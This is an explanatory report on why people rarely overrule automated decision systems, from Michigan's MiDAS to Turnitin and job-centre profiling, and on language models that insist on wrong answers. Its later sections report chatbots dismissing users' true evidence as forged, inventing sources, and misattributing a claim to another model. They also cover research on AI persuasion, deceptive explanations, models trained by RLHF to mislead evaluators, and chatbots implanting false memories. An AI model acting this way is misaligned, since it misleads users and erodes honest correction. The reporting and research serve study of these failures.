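Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraudulent claims. People it flagged could lose their cases without ever learning that they had something to disprove. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system was wrong in 93% of those it reviewed.

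Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained suggest that the system had a fault in importing data. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed as a result. Even complete data would have been weak support for the accusation, because fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two records may just as well come from an employer's mistake or a claimant's misunderstanding.

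The claimants typically knew why they had claimed benefits and might have had pay stubs to support their claims. To contest an accusation, they needed to hear about it in time and know which figures it rested on, and the agency controlled both. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed in 2014 to give the accused proper notice, so they could not file timely appeals. A federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes claimants' allegations that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts many people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits, gave them ten days to reply, and treated silence as fraud.

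Failing to respond is poor evidence of guilt under those conditions, because innocent people who never saw the questionnaire would also fail to respond. Under the agency's procedure, missing the message still led to a finding of fraud, which became harder to undo after the appeal deadline.

The people who did appeal usually won. Open Minds reports that appeals affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings. This does not establish the 92% error rate that Open Minds infers from it, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, and a fraud finding can fail for lack of proof even if the person cheated. The state's own 93% figure is better evidence because it does not depend on who appealed, but it covers only some of the flagged cases. If the roughly 20,000 people the state cleared were 93% of the cases it reviewed, it had reviewed about 21,500 cases, or 40% of the flags. Bridge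 Michigan later put the number of flagged people with valid claims at 40,000.

Lawsuits and the state's review eventually brought remedies that individual appeals could not. Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. By then, many people had long since repaid money they were entitled to keep.

### An essay with a score of 100%

AI-text detectors estimate how much of a piece of writing came from a language model. When software flags a student's essay as copied, a teacher can compare the essay with the original. With an AI-text detector there is no original, so the teacher can't check the result that way, and the student can't use a comparison to show that it is wrong.

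Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay in autumn 2024. Turnitin's AI-detection software gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* (2026) says that Newby belonged to a university programme for students with autism and related disorders, where he was tutored on the essay. According to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* (2025), Newby says he spent 15 to 20 hours on the essay and claims in his lawsuit that Oelze thought it "too advanced" for a first-year student.

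A score of 100% means that Turnitin's software attributed all of the text to AI. Like a face-recognition system's similarity score, it is not the probability that the accusation is true. Oelze had graded thousands of papers, so his impression added some evidence, but he and the software were judging the same text. The other faculty members, whose review the university cited when it rejected Newby's appeal, were presumably judging that text too. Tutors who help a student with his grammar could make his essay look too advanced even if he used no AI.

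A student in this position has to prove how they wrote something. The best evidence is dated drafts or the version history that some word processors save, but an honest student may have kept neither, having had no need for them before the accusation. Even a version history is not conclusive, because a cheat can type out a chatbot's essay slowly. Newby's tutors were potential witnesses, and they worked in the university's own programme, so Adelphi could have asked them what they had seen.

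Newsday reports that the university told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that Oelze had also considered the essay's content and other factors. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that the finding and the rejection of the appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

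Newby had sued under a New York procedure that lets a court decide whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, notes that he also claimed Adelphi had denied him a fair and impartial opportunity to be heard. The judge did not have to decide who wrote the essay, which helped Newby because he might never have been able to prove that he did.

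His success is unusual so far. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), from a commercial site, lists one clear win for a student, two for schools and three undecided cases. Not all six involve a detector. According to the tracker, every decision has depended on process, such as whether the hearing was fair, and no court has ruled a detector unlawful. Six lawsuits are very weak evidence of how often universities accuse honest students, because most of those students will never sue over a grade.

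Britain's call for evidence lists plagiarism-detection software, alongside Horizon, among the programs a new rule on computer evidence might cover. But the call concerns criminal trials, so a university disciplinary panel could continue to presume that its detector works.

### Did the staff simply trust the computer?

Automation bias is a common explanation for this, and it fits Adelphi fairly well. The university defended Turnitin as accurate, its staff seem to have believed it was, and there is no sign that anyone hid evidence of the detector's errors.

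Officials' excessive trust in the machine's output poorly explains what happened in Michigan. MiDAS was "designed to operate without human oversight", according to Bridge Michigan, and officials could not have trusted its output too much in cases they never looked at. The people who decided to run the system this way may have been overconfident in it, but that was a decision about staffing and cost, which caseworkers could not have corrected by being more sceptical.

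Robodebt's computers did what the government wanted them to do. Anyone who understood a casual job could see what was wrong with the averaging, and for nearly three years critics pointed it out in public. The Royal Commission's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme’s legality" and on the lengths to which public servants went to oblige ministers. Those ministers wanted savings. Moving the burden of proof saved money whatever anyone thought of the computer, because the department no longer had to gather the payslips itself and could collect from everyone who failed to find theirs. (Frontline staff had pressures of their own, a separate subject.)

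Trust in Horizon explains the Post Office's conduct least well. People who trust a system would expect its error records to support them, so they have little reason to withhold those records from a defendant. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. In 2015 the Post Office also closed its mediation scheme and dismissed Second Sight, the independent firm investigating Horizon.

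None of this proves that everyone at the Post Office knew the convictions were false. Organizations fight expensive lawsuits when they think the claims are wrong, and lawyers resist handing over documents out of habit. Solicitors Journal says that the Post Office knew about bugs, whereas The Independent reports the inquiry's milder conclusion that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. Someone could know about a bug without connecting it to a particular conviction, and an investigator in one office may never have heard what an engineer in another had found. The police have not decided who, if anyone, committed a crime. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said in 2026 that they were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending charges.

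Concealing a system's faults can also lead other people to trust it sincerely. A juror who was told that Horizon was robust, but not about its bugs or the similar shortfalls at other branches, had good reason to doubt the sub-postmaster. Showing that juror the error log would have helped more than telling them to be more sceptical of computers.

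## Why reviewing staff rarely overrule the system

Between 2014 and 2019, counsellors in Polish job centres could change the profile that software assigned to each unemployed person they interviewed, but they rarely did. The three profiles determined what help people could apply for. About a third of people were placed in the lowest profile, which excluded them from all the regular programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. A later estimate is higher, but still below 4%.

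The counsellors had a low opinion of the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Counsellors also knew how to reject a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once. They had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, so changing 0.58% of profiles works out at one or two changes per counsellor.

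Too much trust in the machine can't explain this. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that research on over-reliance has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the policies and workplace conditions under which people review outputs.

### What it cost to disagree

Polish counsellors had very little time. The profile rested on 24 questions. The software filled in eight from existing records, and the counsellor covered the other 16 in an interview. In December 2014 the interview lasted an average of 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

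A counsellor who accepted the profile had nothing more to do, but one who changed it had to type a justification that the ministry could check later. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Counsellors also had little evidence to set against the profile. The ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers, because it suspected unemployed people of lying to get better help. Interviewees couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked, so they couldn't point out wrong ones. Some didn't know that the conversation was a profiling interview. The ministry's handbook gave counsellors one reason to change a profile, a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers,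 so the override served more to guard against dishonest claimants than to correct faulty scores.

A heavy mental load may lead people to rely too much on automation they trust very little, according to research reviewed in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023). People with only one task can do the same if the output is hard to check.

### Disagreement that leaves no record

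The 0.58% figure covers only open disagreement. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, but homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for homeless people instead. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the software calculated.

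Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it openly but sometimes worked around it. The rule meant to make staff accountable for overrides gave them a motive to override the system covertly. A counsellor who expects the wrong profile can choose answers that lead to a different one, and the log then records that the counsellor agreed with the system. This may help or harm the person being profiled, but nobody can check the counsellor's reasons because the counsellor never had to write any.

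### When only a rejection needs a reason

The UK Home Office has a similar rule for a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which recommends what officials should do about people facing immigration enforcement. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials must give a written explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. Its report drew on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International.

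There are decent arguments for making people justify an override. The reasons can help developers find faults, and having to give them may discourage prejudice. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation to impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white ones. But the Home Office's reported rule adds work only when staff override the system, even though wrongly accepting a recommendation can do just as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

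A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a reviewer considers only their own interests. Let W be the trouble of writing up an override, B the blame for overriding an output that turns out to be right, and A the blame for accepting one that turns out to be wrong. Overriding is then worthwhile only if:

chance that the output is wrong > (B + W) ÷ (A + B)

If wrong overrides and wrong acceptances bring equal blame and overriding requires no paperwork, the reviewer should override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. But if a wrong override brings 10 units of blame, a wrong acceptance brings 2, and the paperwork for any override is as burdensome as 1 unit of blame, the reviewer should override only when more than 11/12 (about 92%) sure that the output is wrong. If the paperwork is at least as burdensome as the blame for a wrong acceptance, overriding is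 never worthwhile, even when the reviewer is certain that the output is wrong.

The model leaves out conscience, which leads many caseworkers to do extra work to help a stranger. But it shows that a reviewer can judge outputs well and still accept most of the wrong ones, in which case training them to spot errors would change little.

### Targets that reward agreement

Some employers have allegedly judged staff by how closely they follow a system's output. nH Predict, a tool from a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health-news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, after earlier allowing 3%. Staff who missed this target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal.

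For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager could give one patient more time only by giving others less. The case manager would then have to weigh evidence that a patient was still too ill to go home against a target unrelated to that patient's condition.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide and that staff do not use it to decide coverage. Families of patients have sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The suit's 90% error rate is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and, as in Michigan, people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected.

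ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx picked out treatments that did not match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software that speeds up payment, and that it does not stop anyone from getting care because the review happens after treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx go ahead.

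If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, the doctors had no time to open a patient's file. They therefore had no evidence to weigh against the software's result, so automation bias doesn't explain why they accepted it. Cigna's best answer would be that a mismatch between two billing codes needs no medical judgement. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's result, and it doesn't help a patient whose file explains the mismatch.

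General production targets can have a similar but milder effect. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* quotes Democratic congresswoman Nikki Budzinski as saying that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) "routinely punishes its employees for not meeting production standards" while giving them unreliable tools. She also says that the VA has lost 2,700 claims examiners to staff cuts since January 2025. These are a critic's claims, but the mechanism is plausible. Even a quota that isn't tied to accepting the system's output discourages overrides if rejecting an output takes longer than accepting it.

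### Evidence that never reaches the reviewer

The VA's examiners may also lack the evidence they would need to disagree. Its Automated Decision Support tool, introduced in December 2021, gathers veterans' records and summarizes the medical evidence before an examiner decides the claim. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that employees have complained to Congress and veterans' groups that the tool routinely misses key details. An examiner who reads only the summary can't tell what it leaves out. To find out, the examiner would have to read the whole file, which would take up the time the tool was meant to save.

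The department's count of errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 in the 2021 financial year to more than 329,000 in 2026. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. The rise alone doesn't show whether it does, because the numbers of claims and staff also changed. But more claims can't be the whole explanation, because KSL also reports that senior reviewers have sent back a growing share of decisions. Comparing similar claims handled with and without the tool would be necessary to find out whether it is responsible.

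Much of the saving from automation comes from people spending less time on each case, and reviewers need that time to find evidence against the system's output. The computer scientist Austin Clyde goes further in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (2021), arguing that an organization with enough workers to review every decision properly would not need the automation. He overstates the point, since checking an answer can be much quicker than producing one, and an agency can reserve careful checks for doubtful cases.

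### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. She compares the person nearest a failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person, who barely controlled the system, protects the system and the organization behind it.

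One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, when it had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading display, and Elish argues that blaming the accident on human error hid how little control the operators had.

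At the hearing that FedScoop covered, a VA official said that trained employees decide every disability claim and that AI only supports them. He meant this as reassurance, but it also makes an employee responsible for every wrong decision, including those in which the tool failed to pass on the decisive record. Clyde likewise complains that reviewers in general are expected to take responsibility for decisions without having any power over the system.

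Blame for accepting a wrong output can be severe for the few reviewers it reaches and still have little effect on how the others work. The risk of blame would raise A, the downside of accepting a wrong output in the model above, but such an error usually comes to light years later, if at all, whereas a supervisor can question an override the same afternoon.

How much blame a reviewer deserves depends on what they could have found out and done, so Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. Officer Jager in Reno had about 80 minutes, two valid licences and the power to let Killinger go. He had far more control over the outcome than a counsellor with five minutes and a questionnaire.

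### An employee who had the numbers

A reviewer who sees one wrong output at a time can easily take it for an isolated mistake. A technologist at the Department of Veterans Affairs had data on the whole system, and he lost his job after presenting it. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the technologist joined in October 2020 on a federal fellowship to help shorten the wait for disability decisions. The department expected CAAPI, an AI tool that classified claims, to save three to five days per decision and $1.5 million in labour.

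The fellow tested the tool and told his supervisor in March 2021 that it was making wrong predictions. In a larger analysis of 716,000 claims, he found that the tool delayed them by five days on average and by nine weeks in complicated cases. The VA approved his blog post describing the problems, then put a new version into production without changing the part that made the predictions. He took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May.

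In July, the VA withdrew the tool, acknowledging that it probably did not reduce waiting times. The chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract the day before. The VA removed the fellow on 7 July 2021, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

The board that hears federal employees' appeals dismissed his whistleblower case for lack of jurisdiction. On 22 September 2026, a federal appeals court reversed that decision, finding his warnings "detailed and facially well-supported". The board can now consider his case, but nobody has yet decided whether the VA removed him because of what he disclosed or for another reason. His evidence eventually persuaded the department, unlike most of the contrary evidence in this report, but a colleague who saw what happened to him would have had little encouragement to do the same.

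### Reading a low override rate

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases and concluded that the decision is being left to an algorithm. The 95% is not an official figure, because Eticas, a Spanish organization that audits algorithms, worked from outside the system after the Spanish ministry did not act on its offer of an internal audit. In Catalonia, prison staff depart from RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending, about 3% of the time, according to press reports. That figure is also second-hand and deserves less weight than the Polish ministry's own count.

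Eticas's conclusion may be true, but the 95% figure doesn't prove it. If VioGén's scores were right 95% of the time and officers changed only the wrong ones, they would also keep 95%. Staff should seldom overrule an accurate system, so a low override rate is a warning sign only if there is reason to think the system is wrong more often than staff overrule it.

In Poland, the ministry designed the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the other two, without trying to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. It later changed the shares to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed, although nothing about those people had changed. Many were presumably borderline cases in which either profile was defensible. But because the profiles depended so much on where the ministry set the cutoffs, one would expect counsellors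 to disagree with the system more than once in 170 cases.

A higher override rate would not necessarily be better. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low. Officers overruled it and made the assessment worse by lowering the rating to no appreciable risk without further inquiries. In September 2020, a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for her inadequate protection.

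An agency can tell careful agreement from rubber-stamping only if it knows which outputs were wrong, including those its staff accepted. It could have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again from the full files, without seeing the output. If the original reviewers were no more likely to override an output when the new decision contradicted it than when the new decision supported it, their review was adding nothing. Records of how long each reviewer spent, which documents they opened and whether they edited the inputs would help explain why.

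An agency could also stop requiring written reasons for overrides in some offices and see whether overrides increase. An increase would show that the paperwork had been suppressing disagreement, but only a second review of those cases could show whether the extra overrides were correct. Proposals for institutional oversight, such as the one in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), depend on somebody collecting this kind of evidence.

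### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

A technical fault let researchers check this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate phone reports that a child may be neglected or abused. Since 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

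For a time, the software fed some wrong inputs into the model, so call workers saw some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had done. They found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff were not simply ignoring the tool, because their decisions had changed after the county introduced it.

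Call workers heard the caller's account of what had happened to the child, which the model did not use. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, which let them check some of the information the model had used. If the score was high because of a faulty input, they might find nothing alarming in either the records or the call.

A wrong score in this study is one that the software miscalculated. The label doesn't imply that the researchers knew which children were in danger, and a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can notice when a score doesn't fit the case, but weaker evidence that they would notice a flaw in the model itself, because the records would then match the inputs and staff would have no discrepancy to find.

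## When a language model insists and the user gives way

Call workers in Allegheny County could disagree with a risk score, but they got no reply from it. A language model replies to objections, and when it repeats a wrong answer, it usually gives new reasons. The user can reject the answer without getting a supervisor's approval or typing a justification, so if someone with good evidence still gives way, the cause is probably in the conversation itself.

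### How a model handles contrary evidence

A language model's answer depends on its training and on the text it receives, which includes the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. The training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Later news can reach the model only in the text it receives, either because the user enters it or because the product adds web search results.

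A model without search can't check the BBC's website to see whether a pasted BBC report is real. It can only assess how plausible the text is, using training data from before the event. Some suspicion is sensible, because people do paste invented articles, and a model that accepted all of them would be useless for checking rumours. But the more surprising a true report is, the harder it is to get the model to accept it.

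A model that rejects a user's evidence generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can cite facts and sources that don't exist. A user describes a case of invented links in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum. While converting a website to a new format, Google's Gemini model offered to add links supporting what the site said about a war. Every link led to an error page, which the user discovered only by checking them.

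### The president who was "still in power"

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face charges. In April, a blogger mentioned this to ChatGPT, which replied that Maduro was still in power. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces the argument that followed, in which the blogger gave increasingly detailed evidence.

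| What the blogger offered | Why ChatGPT rejected it |
|---|---|
| A list of sources, including CNN, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress | The list could come from a search error or from spoofed pages |
| The text of a BBC report | It had spacing errors in the byline, the stray word "ADVERTISEMENT" and a "too cinematic" tone |
| The text of an Associated Press report | Some phrases were slightly off, and the story was "almost too coherent" |
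| A passage from President Trump's State of the Union address | It read like a pastiche of Trump and matched no record that ChatGPT could verify |
| The whole address | It described too many momentous events and fitted the other documents too neatly |

Text copied from a web page with adverts often contains stray words and spacing errors like these. They suggest that the blogger had copied the report, not that anyone had forged it.

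ChatGPT mainly argued that such a raid would have produced overwhelming coverage and that there was none. This is a good argument for someone who can check the news, but the conversation shows no sign of a web search, and a model without search has no access to coverage of events after its training cutoff. ChatGPT would therefore have found no coverage whether or not the raid had happened, so the missing coverage had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have carried no weight.

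The blogger also had no way to pass the tests that ChatGPT set. It first required the text of an actual article, and after rejecting two, it required a working link or a video from the court. It treated gaps in the BBC report as signs of forgery, but it also treated agreement among the later documents as evidence against them. No document could have disproved Officer Jager's theory about Killinger's licence either.

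Later that day, the blogger brought up headlines about a soldier who had bet on the raid. ChatGPT offered to look into whether the capture had happened, and the blogger told it to go ahead. Its reply cited no new source and drew on "the material in this conversation", much of which it had earlier called fabricated. It now said that Maduro appeared to be in American custody but that the details were murky. The blogger had been right all along, and neither ChatGPT's long refusal nor its partial concession reliably reflected how strong the evidence was.

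The blogger also pasted in a column by the writer Abe Gurko. ChatGPT had told Gurko that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, months after Zohran Mamdani took office. Gurko reports that ChatGPT accepted his correction, then again denied that Mamdani was mayor when he showed it a draft of the column. In the blogger's conversation, ChatGPT wrongly attributed that second denial to Claude, a rival model from Anthropic, and cited it as independent support for its own position.

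The blog is self-published, and the blogger doesn't say which version of ChatGPT they used or whether search was available. The blogger, who had followed the news for months and read it in several places, never gave way. A user who half-remembered one headline could have received the same confident replies with much less evidence against them.

### What search changed

A cleaner comparison is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's trial of Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced the model. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model kept denying that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, it replied that he had faked them with AI and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries.

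Karpathy then noticed that the connection to Google Search was off. After he switched it on, the model ran a search, conceded, and apologized for "gaslighting" him. Karpathy's articles hadn't changed, but now the model had matching evidence that didn't come from him. The model attributed its mistake to training data that ended in 2024. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits what happened when Karpathy turned search on.

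Access to search doesn't help if the product doesn't use it. On the morning of Maduro's capture, Wired asked four AI services about it, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those (Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces part of the article). ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and offered reasons for the user's supposed confusion, such as sensational headlines. The search service Perplexity suggested that any such claims came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's model got it right.

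Wired called this expected behaviour from models with old training data. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the problem was how the product determines when to search. Searching costs money and takes time, and companies don't disclose what triggers a search.

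Two answers to one question can't show how often this goes wrong, and coverage had grown between them. But Perplexity's explanation supports the same conclusion. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used fewer resources to answer it. A question about an astonishing event may look like a hoax, so the system could use fewer resources on the questions that most need a search.

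A model can also search and then doubt the results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 displays before it answers. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found real news pages dated 2026 but described them in its reasoning as signs of "alternate reality or satire". It still gave the right name. According to the post, the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, after wasting effort treating the present as hypothetical.

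Telling the model the date doesn't always correct the error either. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an AI newsletter writer reports that the developer's instructions gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated both the date and the newsletter's true contents as fiction. Two people can also get different answers from what they think is the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's consumer app and the wrong year in its tool for developers. Another user suggested that only the app let the model look up the date. These posts describe individual users' experiences, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

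Search also helps only with published facts. If a user disputes a model's account of what their manager said at a meeting, the model can't look it up, and its reply will rest on what usually happens at meetings.

### More claims than anyone can check

A model replies almost at once, and it can sound as fluent and confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Each reply may contain several new arguments. A user who knows that one claim is false has to decide whether the others might still be right, and checking them takes much longer than reading them.

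*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that quantity matters. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI changed opinions more than the debaters did, even though the debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

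The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They also tested a version of the AI whose replies had to be about as short and as slow as the debaters'.

| | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
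| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. It also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than twice as long as the typical 14-minute conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won by supplying more information. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But the restriction changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered more. The number of claims also can't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they then made between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

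The AI does not seem to have succeeded by sounding emphatic. It used fewer words of strong conviction than the humans did, though also fewer hedges, and controlling for these differences did not reduce its lead.

Most worrying for someone disputing a fact, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

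The experiments don't show that a person with a valid licence or a payslip would abandon that evidence. The topics were policies, on which people can reasonably differ, rather than facts that participants could prove. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, whereas ChatGPT had no such instruction when it denied Maduro's capture. Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, so their trust in computers can't account for the result. The chat window blocked copying and pasting, so nobody could paste an article into the conversation as the blogger did.

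Much of the effect was temporary. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A person who gives way in a conversation may therefore drift back to their earlier view, but by then they may already have acted on the answer.

### Steering people towards false answers

In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion on questions with right and wrong answers. People took a quiz for money while either a paid human or a language model tried to steer their answers. In the original 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more often than the humans did, whether it was arguing for the right answer or a wrong one. Its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy and earnings.

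In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version did nearly as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracies, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect. This suggests that persuading people of the conspiracies depended on false claims, so a user who checks what the model says has a real chance of finding the flaw. But the participants started out unsure, and someone with firm contrary evidence might have been harder to persuade.

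An AI's explanation can mislead people even without a back-and-forth argument. Danry and colleagues showed people news headlines with an AI's verdict on whether each was true. Wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more with a deceptive explanation than without one. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, but explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict.

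This fits the wider research reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). In one experiment described there, when answers came with explanations, users thought they were better, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on the ones that were wrong. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

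In 2024, Wen and colleagues raised the possibility that ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people who had a few minutes to check an answer were more likely to approve a wrong one, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

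Researchers who later examined the paper's code reported serious bugs in the training set-up, and when they corrected one of the experiments they did not find the effect. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about current models. The broader worry has better support. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and others, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But it studied models that researchers had deliberately made persuasive, whereas Wen and colleagues had claimed that the problem arises by accident.

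### False memories

Sometimes a user's only evidence is a memory, which the conversation can alter. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then had most of them answer questions about it, five of which were misleading. One asked about the place where the robbers had left their car, although they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered a written survey, some a chatbot with a fixed script, and some a language model that responded to their answers and reinforced wrong ones.

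Participants questioned by the language model formed over three times as many false memories as those who weren't questioned, and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. The model misled them on 36.4% of the misleading questions. A week later, they still had as many false memories.

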